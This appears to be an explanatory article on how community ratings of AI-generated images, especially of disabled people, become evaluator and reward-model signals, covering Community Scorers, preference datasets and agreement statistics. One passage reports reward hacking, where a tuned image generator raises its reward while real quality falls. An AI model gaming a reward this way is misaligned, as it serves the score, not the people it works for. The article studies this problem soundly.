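# Community Ratings of Generated Images as a Training Signal

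## How ratings of generated images become a training signal

A text-to-image model, or image generator, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. Since about 2023, researchers have collected human judgements of these pictures and used them to score, select and improve what the models make. Most judgements come from paid annotators or users of image apps. A community rating comes from the group that a picture shows or affects, such as the members of a disability organisation or the residents of a city, or from someone acting on that group's behalf.

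For example, Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa, a Kenyan non-profit for people with vision impairments, worked with Microsoft researchers on a Community Library of about 400 real photographs. The organisation chose and described the photographs to show how its community wants the world to see it. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this organisation and two others, both for people with dwarfism, built their libraries. One of the Kenyan photographs shows a blind woman arranging products on the shelves of her shop while a sighted assistant helps. Its description became a prompt specifying a middle-aged blind owner holding two beauty products, tidy tagged shelves and a scene in Kenya, and an image generator made a new picture from that prompt.

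The organisation's community lead, who rates images for the community, then looked at the new picture alongside its description and scored it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The lead was judging preferred representation, the term *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses for the way a community wishes to be portrayed. The stored record contains only an image identifier, the prompt, the name of the generator, the community and the score. In one published record, a picture of a visually impaired person scattering grain has a score of 2. Suppose the picture of the shopkeeper also gets a 2.

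### Three uses for one number

Developers can use the ratings to train an evaluator model, which scores images automatically in place of a person. The evaluator takes the picture and the prompt as input and outputs a score. Training compares that score with the lead's rating of 2 and adjusts the evaluator's internal settings to shrink the gap. After training on a few hundred rated pictures, the evaluator can score images that no human has looked at. One such evaluator, a Community Scorer, was trained on the Kenyan ratings. It is built on a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text.

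The evaluator can then filter the generator's output. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, so different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, and some of those pictures are much better than others. Before the user sees them, the filter discards any that score below a threshold, which was 4 in the Community Scorer tests. Filtering doesn't change the generator, which still produces bad pictures, but users see fewer of them.

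A method closely related to filtering is to generate many images and show only the one that scores highest. It works well but takes a lot of computation. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested it with the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the paper's scoring model picked the best of 64 images, human judges preferred the pick to the generator's ordinary output 73% of the time. When the generator was instead retrained with the same scoring model, so that it needed to make only one image, judges preferred the result 58% of the time. Retraining therefore kept some of the benefit while using far less computation per picture.

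That retraining is the third use, and it usually relies on a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score any output. The generator makes a batch of pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones and less likely to produce pictures like the low-scoring ones. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

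Reward models for images mostly learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two pictures is better, and not from scores like the lead's 2. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests. If the reward model gives pictures A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula turns the difference into a probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

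When two pictures have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring picture's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so a confident wrong guess is penalised much more than a hesitant one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every picture's score changes nothing. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a community lead's rating of 2, which means "poor".

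Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs to adjust the generator directly, without a reward model. It makes the preferred picture in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the generator's starting point. Researchers used DPO with LIVS, a dataset in which Montréal residents compared generated images of public spaces. The Kenyan ratings would first need to be converted into pairs. For example, three pictures of the shopkeeper with scores of 2, 4 and 4 give two usable pairs and one tie. Nobody has reported doing this. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* covers evaluation and filtering, and mentions reward models only as a possible use.

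### Measuring with a score and training on it

The same software can serve as an evaluator or a reward model, but its mistakes have different consequences in each role. If an evaluator wrongly gives a bad picture a 4, somebody reads one wrong number, but if a reward model does so, the generator learns to make more pictures like that one, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. This is called reward hacking.

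This happens with very large datasets too. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare images without knowing which model made them. They then tuned a strong open generator, FLUX.2-dev, on that reward alone. The reward kept climbing while real quality levelled off and then fell. Even at its best point, the tuned model won only 51% of comparisons against the original, as judged by another AI model. A second generator, Ideogram 4, won only 27%, even with an extra reward for legible text. A later version with added checks still put garbled writing on a napkin when the prompt had asked for no text, and turned a storybook illustration into something like a photograph.

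Ban and colleagues fixed most of this by adding different kinds of rewards. They used checklists of each prompt's requirements, plus detectors that cancel the preference reward when they detect a known trick. With these in place, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on the Arena leaderboard, where people judge the images.

Part of the trouble may be that reward models learn what people like from preference data better than they learn to recognize what an image shows. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that widely used reward models are poor at counting objects and working out how they relate, and that training on preferences makes an initially capable model worse at both. This matters for the shopkeeper example, where the scorer has to recognize who is helping whom. A scorer can therefore be good enough for reporting results but still risky to train a generator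 against.

### Where general preference data came from

None of the datasets that set the pattern asked a depicted community for anything. They do differ a good deal in whom they asked.

Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional annotation company. Candidates studied a rulebook and took a test, and those who agreed too little with the researchers and with each other were not hired. The annotators scored images from 1 to 7 for fidelity, match to the prompt and overall quality, then ranked four to nine images per prompt from best to worst. Inspectors checked the results.

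*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from the people who wrote the prompts, on the premise that paid strangers are the wrong people to ask. The researchers built a web app and advertised it on social media. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the process repeated until the user moved on. The scoring model trained on these choices predicted users' picks 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human "experts" and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the user had wanted, so the model's higher score is weak evidence of superhuman performance. Neither the model nor the experts came close to predicting every pick.

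Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, returned to using contractors, partly because it is hard to check anonymous web users for bias. They published their annotators' gender, age, education and employment. Of the 57 annotators, 32 were women and 25 were men, and 37 were aged between 25 and 35. Their comparison of datasets lists them as "expert", although the text describes them as average annotators without art training. For most of the training data, a single annotator ranked each group of pictures.

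*Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) infers preferences from users' behavior, without asking them any questions. The researchers worked at Picsart, a photo-editing platform, and counted how often its users chose someone else's generated image to edit, which the platform calls a remix. They treated a picture with many remixes as better than one with few. They describe this as community feedback, but the community is the platform's user base, and a remix records that a picture is handy for editing. It doesn't measure whether the people in the picture would like it.

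| Dataset | Who judged | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, from Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators from a professional firm | 24 | 136,892 |
| Pick-a-Pic, from Kirstain and colleagues | Users of a research web app | 6,394 | 968,965 |
| Human Preference Dataset v2, from Wu and colleagues | Contract annotators, including 7 checkers | 57 | 798,090 |
| Picsart Image-Social, from Isajanyan and colleagues | Users of an editing platform | about 1.5 million | about 3 million |

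By 2026 these datasets are old. Their images come from generators much weaker than current ones, and *Linear-DPO* (2026) warns that training a newer generator on Pick-a-Pic or Human Preference Dataset v2 can make it worse. Researchers still use them, though. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, uses a later release of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs.

The replacements are newer and mostly larger. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extends the contractor-rated data to 1.17 million comparisons and adds real photographs and newer generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 pairs from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image, with separate judgements for beauty and for following the prompt. The Arena votes are the largest of these collections, and size helps. When Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on 10,000 votes, the generator they tuned with it (this time with the checklists) beat the original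 54% of the time, compared with 64% when they used all the votes. A community organisation with a few hundred ratings has far fewer than even the smaller of those two training sets.

### Who is doing the rating

It helps to keep the shopkeeper picture fixed and change the person looking at it.

A crowd worker looks at a generated image for pay, as one of many small tasks, following instructions that somebody else wrote. Thieme and colleagues call this the dominant way of gathering human annotations and note that the workers get little or no context. The contract annotators above had more training, but they also knew neither the shop nor the person who wanted the picture. A user wrote the prompt, so she knows what the picture is for. If she needs it for an advertisement, she can tell at once whether it will do, but she may know nothing about blindness.

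A stakeholder is anyone the picture can affect. That includes blind Kenyans, and arguably the employers and teachers who form their ideas of blind people from such images. Thieme and colleagues cite a review which found that most AI projects that consult stakeholders do so in one-off exercises. They also describe the growing use of proxies, where a designer or researcher familiar with a group answers in its place.

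A community member belongs to the group shown in the image and rates it from her own experience, so a rating of 2 means she finds the portrayal poor. When a community representative gives a 2 on the group's behalf, it means the portrayal falls short of what the group has agreed it wants. The Kenyan community lead rated as a representative, and the lead's claim to speak for the group rests on months of consultation, though one could still contest it.

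One person can have several of these roles at once, and most datasets record the person's judgement but not their role. Pick-a-Pic's 6,394 users may well have included relatives of blind people, or people with dwarfism, but the dataset lists every user's choices under an anonymous identifier.

### One standard or several

A standard reward model learns to give each picture a single score that applies to everyone. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) criticizes this approach for assuming a "monolithic preference distribution", in which all raters have the same taste.

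The way researchers collect the data can also filter out legitimate differences in taste. Annotators for ImageReward worked from a rulebook that classes a picture of someone eating noodles by hand as "incorrect", because people eat noodles with utensils. The rulebook lists this point of table manners alongside errors of anatomy, such as Spider-Man having too many legs. Ma and colleagues admitted only annotators who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and then trained only on pairs where the annotators strongly agreed. Both steps are sensible ways to remove careless ratings, but they also remove the ratings of people who have a reason to see a picture differently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one reward model cannot represent the variety of human aesthetics, and suggest training several.

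Some researchers have started to model differences in taste directly. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a dataset for predicting what each rater likes, in which 205 identified people rated 5,000 images, with about 15 ratings per image. A community's standard differs from individual taste because its members have to work it out together. Anja Thieme says in Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* that "there isn't a ground truth for how people should be represented."

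There is some evidence that the two kinds of standard differ. Human Preference Score v2 agreed little with the leads of the three disability organisations, at 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the same ordering of pictures and 0 means no relation. A picture of the shopkeeper can be sharp and well lit, with tidy shelves, but show others looking after her when the community wanted to see her running a business. If a general score cannot distinguish these two portrayals, the open questions are whether a few hundred community ratings can teach a model to do so, and whose view of the community the model would learn.

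## What a rating records and what it leaves out

The lead of the Short Stature Society of Kenya, one of the two dwarfism organisations that built Community Libraries, rated a generated classroom scene 2, or "bad". In a meeting with Thieme and colleagues, she said the demonstration at the blackboard was good, but the student, who should have been a person of short stature, looked to her more like a child in uniform among average-height classmates. She also said the stepping stool was wrong. Someone could easily fall off it and get injured, and the stools her community normally uses fold up and have a second step.

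The rating of 2 combines all of this into one number. Anyone who sees only that number can't tell that the stool mattered, or whether a safer stool would have raised the rating to 3. An evaluator model trained on the rating also lacks this information. It could learn how stools affect ratings only from a pattern across many pictures, and few of the roughly 300 pictures a lead rates are likely to contain a stool.

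In other ratings, leads took points off when a picture ignored its prompt (for example, by giving no sign that the person was a teacher), got an assistive device wrong, or showed hands and feet at the wrong size. The difference between good and very good often depended on mood, or on whether the portrayal felt respectful. The rating also depends on how the lead weighs these factors. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* gives the example of the Kenyan blindness organisation's lead, who would rate a picture highly if it respectfully showed a student with hands on a braille device, in an inclusive and recognizably Kenyan classroom, even if the generator had drawn the device imperfectly.

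Other ways of asking would have recorded other parts of the lead's opinion of the classroom scene. The separate scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Form of judgement | What it would keep from the classroom example | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 2 | Weigh everything, then make one decision |
| Pairwise comparison | Worse than some other picture | Weigh the faults of one picture against different faults in another |
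| Separate scores | Blackboard 4, student 2, stool 1 | Make several decisions, on criteria that somebody chose beforehand |
| Marked regions | A box around the student and one around the stool | Point at each fault, if it has a location |
| Written reason | The stool needs a second step | Put the fault into words, picture after picture |

### Why the leads gave a single score

Earlier versions of the task asked leads to compare pictures and to judge different aspects of a picture separately. Neither worked well.

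When two pictures were bad in unrelated ways, the leads found both equally poor and couldn't consistently say which was worse. One might infantilise a disabled person, for example, and the other might erase the disability. A forced choice between them would be close to a coin flip, but training would treat it as a preference. On a five-point scale, the lead can give both pictures a 1.

Separate scores had a different problem, which was that leads couldn't rate the representation in a picture consistently when the picture itself was poor. If the generator has smeared someone's face, it is hard to say whether the portrayal is dignified. The relevant criteria also changed from picture to picture. Body proportions might matter in one and a white cane in another, while in a third the whole scene might make no sense.

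The researchers also chose an overall score because writing the list of criteria would have meant deciding what matters in a portrayal before the community had a say. An overall score leaves that decision to the lead. Leads could have written the criteria, which would have addressed this concern but not the one about smeared faces. Workload was another factor. The researchers present the five-point scale as a pragmatic choice and don't claim that it is the best one.

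The scores also depend on which pictures the leads saw. To spare them, the researchers first removed offensive images, such as a blind person wearing a blindfold or a person with dwarfism given a beard and pointy ears. They also removed malformed bodies, sexual or violent content, and pictures that erased the disability completely. When a picture failed this check, they generated another from the same prompt, up to ten times. Some infantilised and average-height figures still got through, but a 1 mostly means "among the worst of the pictures that passed". This seems a reasonable trade, though the paper acknowledges that an evaluator trained on these scores may be unreliable on the very worst images.

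### Turning scores into comparisons

Most reward models need pairs, and converting a lead's scores into pairs loses information. If pictures A, B and C, made from the same prompt, have scores of 4, 2 and 2, they yield two ordered pairs (A over B, A over C) and one tie.

Write $\sigma(d)$ for the Bradley–Terry probability that a picture wins when its reward is $d$ points higher. Training on the two ordered pairs then means making this quantity as small as possible:

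$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - \ln \sigma(r_A - r_C)$$

If all three rewards are equal, $L$ is 1.39. It falls to 0.25 when A's reward is two points above both others, and to 0.01 when it is five points above. $L$ keeps falling as the gap grows, so nothing in these pairs makes the reward gap match A's two-point lead in the ratings. In practice, the limits of the model and the length of training eventually stop the gap from growing.

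The conversion also discards how high the scores were. Scores of 5, 4 and 4 give the same pairs as 2, 1 and 1, although all three pictures are good in the first case and none is in the second. Ten sets of scores on the five-point scale produce these same pairs. This matters for filtering, because a model trained only on pairs can't learn where the threshold of 4 lies.

Bradley–Terry can recover the distance between two images' scores when many people judge the same pair. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the formula places A about one point ahead. It estimates this distance from how many people disagree, so a single lead who answers once per pair provides almost no information about it.

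The equation above drops the tie between B and C, so their rewards can end up any distance apart. A developer can instead count the tie as half a win for each picture, which pulls the rewards together. That is right if the lead finds B and C equally bad, but not if she can't compare them.

Comparisons have advantages over ratings. Two pictures that both get a 4 may still differ, and a rater who sees them side by side can often say how. She also doesn't need to keep a consistent idea of what a 4 means from one week to the next.

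### What "no preference" can mean

For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal over two years to collect residents' comparisons of generated images of public spaces. Residents used a slider to compare the images on six criteria, and many of their ratings were neutral. *LIVS* concludes from these neutral ratings that community values are "heterogeneous and often ambiguous". *The urban right to AI* (2026), a thesis that includes the same work, is more careful, noting that a neutral answer may record indifference, ambiguity or an unresolved trade-off.

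A resident asked which of two city squares looks more inviting may leave the slider in the middle for several reasons. She may like both and not mind which one the city builds. The pictures may be too similar or too blurred for her to tell. Or one square may have benches where her mother could rest and the other a lawn where her children could play, and she isn't willing to give up either.

The right response to a neutral answer depends on the reason for it. If the rater is indifferent, a developer can safely ignore the answer. If the pictures are unclear, they should be replaced with better ones. If the answer reflects a real conflict, the residents and the city should discuss it. The thesis therefore keeps neutral answers in the data and treats them as evidence for governance.

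Some of the neutrality seems to come from the pictures. Mushkani and colleagues found that prompts written by people produced more distinctive images than prompts written by a language model, and that this affected how decisive the annotators were. Neutral answers are also common when no deep values are at stake. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to choose between general-purpose generated images, and about half of the answers were "unsure". When they asked which image was funnier, the share rose to 98.6%, presumably because hardly any of the images were funny.

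So neutral answers don't seem to be enough to show that residents hold different values. If residents disagreed with each other, one would expect firm answers in opposite directions. A neutral answer shows at most that the person who gave it is torn.

Slightly improving one picture, for example by adding a tree, and asking again could separate some of these cases. A rater who found the two squares equally good should now prefer the improved one, while a rater torn between benches and a lawn will probably still be torn. A simpler fix is to replace the neutral option with "don't mind", "can't tell" and "can't choose". The middle of the five-point scale needs similar treatment, because raters may give a 3 to a dull picture or to a convincing Kenyan market with a badly drawn white cane in the foreground.

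### Separate scores, marks and reasons

Collins and colleagues found that training on more detailed feedback often doesn't produce a better model. They took about 5,000 generated images, each with overall ratings from nine people, and trained one reward model on the average rating. Other reward models first predicted up to 12 separate attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or whether its objects matched the prompt, and then combined these into an overall score. The model trained on overall ratings alone predicted people's judgements of new images better than the others did.

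A large caveat is that the attribute scores came from AI models, not people, which may explain some of the failure. A second experiment points to another explanation. The researchers made up their own definition of a good image, based on how photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic it was. A reward model that learned those three attributes did better than one trained only on the final verdict, while one that learned other attributes did much worse. Detail therefore helps if somebody knows which details matter. Choosing them is the hard part for a disability organisation, because a general-purpose list is unlikely to include a second step on a stool.

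Detailed ratings also take longer. Annotators spent an average of 53 seconds deciding which of two images was better overall. Judging distortion took 56 seconds, and each of the seven other attributes took between 13 and 24, for a total of about three minutes. At those speeds, a community lead would need about four and a half hours to make 300 overall judgements, and more than fifteen to judge all eight attributes for 300 pairs. Rating single images may well be faster, but the ratio gives some idea of the extra work.

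Developers can act directly on feedback that marks the faulty regions of an image. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Liang, He and colleagues collected annotations on 18,000 images, with three people annotating each one. Annotators placed points on anything implausible or at odds with the prompt, clicked on the words of the prompt that the image had got wrong, and gave four scores. The researchers then trained a model to predict these annotations for new images. An image generator can use the predicted map of faulty areas to repaint only those areas. In the classroom scene, it could redraw the stool without changing the blackboard.

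A mark on an image needs a location, however, and Liang and colleagues note that it was unclear how annotators should mark an object that is absent. This is a serious gap for pictures of disability, because erasing a disability means leaving it out of the image. Annotators could click on the word "blind" in the prompt, but this works only when the prompt names what is missing. Liang and colleagues' model also found only about a third of the words that people had marked.

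Community leads also had some trouble with marking, though on real photographs rather than generated images. Thieme and colleagues asked them to draw labelled boxes around whatever was important in their library pictures. At first the leads weren't sure what an AI model would need, and they boxed things like wall clocks. The marking went better once the researchers limited them to five boxes per picture and to people, animals and objects relevant to the community. Even then, a lead might label a footstool in one picture and miss it in another.

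Written reasons came more easily. Asking why a photograph was a good representation produced the rich descriptions in the Community Libraries. When the leads later rated generated images, the researchers made comments optional to reduce the work. The published example record omits comments, so a developer who trained on such records would get the rating of 2 but not the comment about the stool.

### Checklists written with a community

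Another way to keep the reasons is to collect them once, in advance, and turn them into a rubric, a written checklist that a model can apply to any number of pictures. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this for six objects in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Ten blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed the guide cane, held diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. Nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed a drum and a board game, and eight from Kerala discussed a white-and-gold saree and a racing boat.

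The participants met in hour-long online workshops. They went through 10 pictures of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object, some generated and some real, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them. For each picture they said whether it could represent the object to the general public, and why. Then they listed what mattered most.

From these discussions the researchers wrote between 5 and 10 yes-or-no criteria per object. A guide cane must be shaped like a long stick, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It must not have a curved handle or look like a wooden walking stick, which participants associated with sighted people. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. Some criteria are based more on preference than on fact. Braille notetakers commonly come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but the blind participants wanted pictures to show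 the braille one. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4o write its own checklist for the same device, the checklist required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

A researcher applied the community checklists by hand to the workshop pictures, and the results matched the majority of participants more than 80% of the time. This is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because the criteria came from the workshop discussions. Participants also disagreed on a third of the pictures, so the results could not have matched everyone.

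The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the checklists to 300 new pictures from five image generators. GPT-4o agreed with a researcher's verdict on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. High agreement was easy to reach because the generators drew these objects badly. The researcher passed only 10% of the drums, 8% of the notetakers and none of the boats. On four of the six objects, rejecting every picture would have matched the researcher's verdicts more often than GPT-4o did, though it would never have identified a good picture. GPT-4o did find most of the good ones, except among the board games, where it passed only 22% of those that the researcher had passed.

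GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely by criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells and 43% on the shape of a boat's stern. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones can probably judge shapes better. Criteria such as the material of a drum's head (46%) may stay hard, because people also struggle to judge them from a picture.

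Unlike a score, a checklist shows developers which faults to fix. Most of one generator's drums failed because it had added decorative patterns to the body. The other generators repeatedly left out the black circular membrane on the drum's head.

But the researchers got agreement partly by leaving out points that participants disputed. Participants couldn't agree whether a cane with red reflective tape was an acceptable example, so the checklist doesn't mention tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions risk repeating the dominant view. The Kenyan lead could forgive an imperfect braille device in an otherwise excellent classroom, but the all-or-nothing rule doesn't allow that kind of weighing. The checklists cover single objects, and nobody in the study tried to write one for a whole scene.

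### The argument for thick evaluation

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to scores. They borrow the distinction between thick and thin description from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only that one eye closed, while a thick description includes what the wink meant and to whom. They consider most evaluations of generated images thin, because these evaluations treat representation as having a correct answer and measure the distance from it.

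The evidence comes from 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented alone on the resulting images, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Factual correctness, such as whether a picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower matches the real building, was only one of the participants' concerns. They also noticed what was missing, such as post offices and railway stations, and whether details were specific enough. One saree, for example, looked generally North Indian when it should have been Marathi. Other concerns were whether the parts of a scene belonged together and what the picture implied about the participants themselves.

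One of the Sri Lankan participants did score a picture, giving two out of five to an image of a family at New Year. One child wore more or less the right clothes, but the mother looked European and another child, apparently a boy, was wearing a saree. As in the Kenyan classroom, the score left out much of the judgement behind it.

This weakens the criticism of scores a little. Qadri and colleagues show that people judge images in many ways at once, but not that an informed person's overall score fails to reflect those judgements, which they didn't set out to test. Some of their findings even favour a single score over a checklist. When participants tried to explain what was wrong with an image, they sometimes managed only "there's a vibe". Nobody can write that into a rubric, but a person who senses it can still give the image a low score.

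One of their points that is harder to answer is that people change their minds when they talk to each other. In the Pakistani workshop, participants argued over whether pictures of their cities should look clean or should include the electricity poles and stray cats. Some learned that people elsewhere in the country celebrate the festival of Nauroz quite differently. Someone who rates an image alone might rate it differently after such a conversation.

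Ratings of single images also leave out problems with sets of pictures. A Pakistani participant complained that all the men had beards. There is nothing wrong with a picture of a bearded Pakistani man, and a fair rater might well give each one a 4. The stereotype appears only when someone looks at the pictures together. In another exchange, about women in traditional dress, the same participant proposed that one picture out of four could show a woman from a more modern setting, a request that no score for a single image can record.

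The usual reply is that only simple judgements scale. Training needs a number to increase, and a four-hour discussion doesn't produce one. Thieme and colleagues chose overall scores partly because they are simple to collect and because methods such as RLHF use them. Even checklists may be too slow. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* objects that researchers have to translate each community's knowledge into criteria, and Johnson and colleagues agree that their workshops couldn't cover the thousands of communities a large developer would have to consider. They suggest that a language model write each checklist, that community members review it, and that developers hold workshops only when the checklist is badly wrong.

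Qadri and colleagues concede that thick evaluation is slow and hard to generalise, but they argue that this shows the limits of scale as much as those of their method. They want both kinds of evaluation, with thin measures kept for things like landmarks. Their position is fair, but it leaves developers without instructions. The paper lists how to use such workshops in building a model as future work.

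The Community Library project is a partial answer because it holds the long conversations before collecting the quick scores. The lead of the Kenyan blindness organisation consulted members for three months before rating anything, so at least some of the arguments about how to portray the community had already taken place. The beards remain a problem because the lead still sees one picture at a time, and the Community Scorer paper says its scores don't measure diversity.

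## Evaluator models trained on one community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes three Community Scorers, each trained on the ratings of a single lead. One serves the Kenyan blindness organisation, one the Short Stature Society of Kenya, and one an American organisation for people with dwarfism. The scorers are separate because a single model would have blurred the standards that each community had worked out for itself.

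### Building a scorer

Each Community Library has three to five themes, such as education or employment. The researchers picked 100 of a library's descriptions at random, spread evenly across its themes. They turned each description into a prompt by adding the region and the community's labels for the important people and objects in the photograph. For the shopkeeper, they added the tagged shelves, the sighted assistant and the setting in Kenya. Three image generators then each made one picture from every prompt, for a total of 300 pictures per community.

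The generators were Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The researchers wanted generators of uneven quality because a scorer needs both good and bad portrayals to learn to tell them apart. They chose 300 as a compromise between what training would probably need and what they could ask of one person, and one of the communities supplied fewer.

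While rating, the leads saw the original description, not the expanded prompt, because the researchers wanted their opinions of the portrayal. A lead who saw the full prompt might instead have checked whether the image included the shelves and beauty products it listed, which would test how well the generator follows instructions.

The scorer starts as Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model with 4.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. It receives instructions that name and briefly describe the community, state the disability, and list the five ratings from "very bad" to "very good". It then receives the generated picture and its prompt, and must answer with a single digit. The input doesn't include the community's own photographs, so whatever they express reaches the scorer only through text and the lead's ratings.

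A language model answers by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose that for the shopkeeper picture, which the lead rated 2, Phi-4 starts by giving the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability on the lead's rating:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{lead's rating} \mid \text{picture, prompt})$$

Here $L$ is $-\ln 0.20$, or 1.61. If training raises the probability of a 2 to 0.70, $L$ falls to 0.36. This formula treats the five digits as unrelated symbols. Moving probability from 5 to 3 doesn't lower $L$, even though 3 would be a much smaller mistake. The model has to get the order of the scale from the examples and from what it learned about numbers in earlier training.

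The researchers trained the language part of Phi-4 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. One of Phi-4's attention matrices, for instance, has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or 9.4 million numbers, while its pair of thin matrices has about 1.6 million. Training could also adjust the part of the model that processes images.

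The researchers trained the scorer on about 70% of a community's rated pictures. They used the other 30% to compare versions from different points in training, and kept the one that agreed best with the lead. Ten passes through the data took about two to three and a half hours on a single GPU, so computing is a minor requirement compared with the lead's time.

### Two measures of agreement

The researchers used two statistics to compare a scorer with a lead. Both are easier to follow on a small invented example.

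| Picture | Lead's rating | A general metric | A whole-number scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.31 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0.35 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0.28 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |

Kendall's tau measures whether two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order. For $n$ pictures, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

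$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four pictures make six pairs. The general metric orders five pairs correctly and reverses A and B, so its tau is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

When there are no ties, tau is a rescaling of the share of pairs in the right order, which equals $(1+\tau)/2$, as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out for machine translation metrics in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. A tau of 0.50 therefore means that the scorer orders 75% of pairs as the lead does, and a tau of 0.22 means 61%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

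Ties are unavoidable, though, when a lead rates about a hundred pictures on a five-point scale. Even if she used all five ratings equally often, about a fifth of all pairs would be ties. A scorer that outputs whole numbers also produces many ties, while one that outputs decimals produces hardly any. In machine translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that two scorers built on prompted language models tied between 47% and 70% of pairs, while two that output decimals never tied more than 1.3%.

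The simple formula above, known as tau-a, gives no credit for a tied pair but still counts it in the denominator. A common alternative, tau-b, makes the denominator smaller:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

$T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings and $T_m$ the number tied only in the scorer's output. In the example, the whole-number scorer ties A with B and C with D, and gets the other four pairs right. Its tau-a is $4/6$, the same as the general metric's. Its tau-b is 0.82, while the general metric's is still 0.67. The Community Scorer paper doesn't state which version it used, a small but annoying omission because the choice could move the scorers up or down relative to the general metrics. The percentages are more reliable, because ties pull a positive tau towards zero. A scorer with a tau of 0.50 therefore gets *at least* 75% right among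 the pairs that neither it nor the lead ties.

Tau ignores how far off a score is. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account. *SHOE* (2026), which introduces a metric for models that recognise how people interact with objects, uses it to compare annotators on a scale with five levels. In terms of squared differences, it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{actual}}}{S_{\text{chance}}}$$

$S_{\text{actual}}$ is the average squared difference between the lead's rating and the scorer's rating of the same picture. $S_{\text{chance}}$ is the average expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each rating. A difference of one point counts as 1, a difference of two points as 4, and a difference between a 1 and a 5 as 16.

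In the example, the squared differences between the lead and the whole-number scorer average 0.5. Pairing their ratings at random would give an average of 3.5. Kappa is therefore $1 - 0.5/3.5$, or 0.86. A scorer that gave every picture a 4 would have an average squared difference of 3.5, the same as random pairing gives, so its kappa would be 0 even though it rated picture B exactly right.

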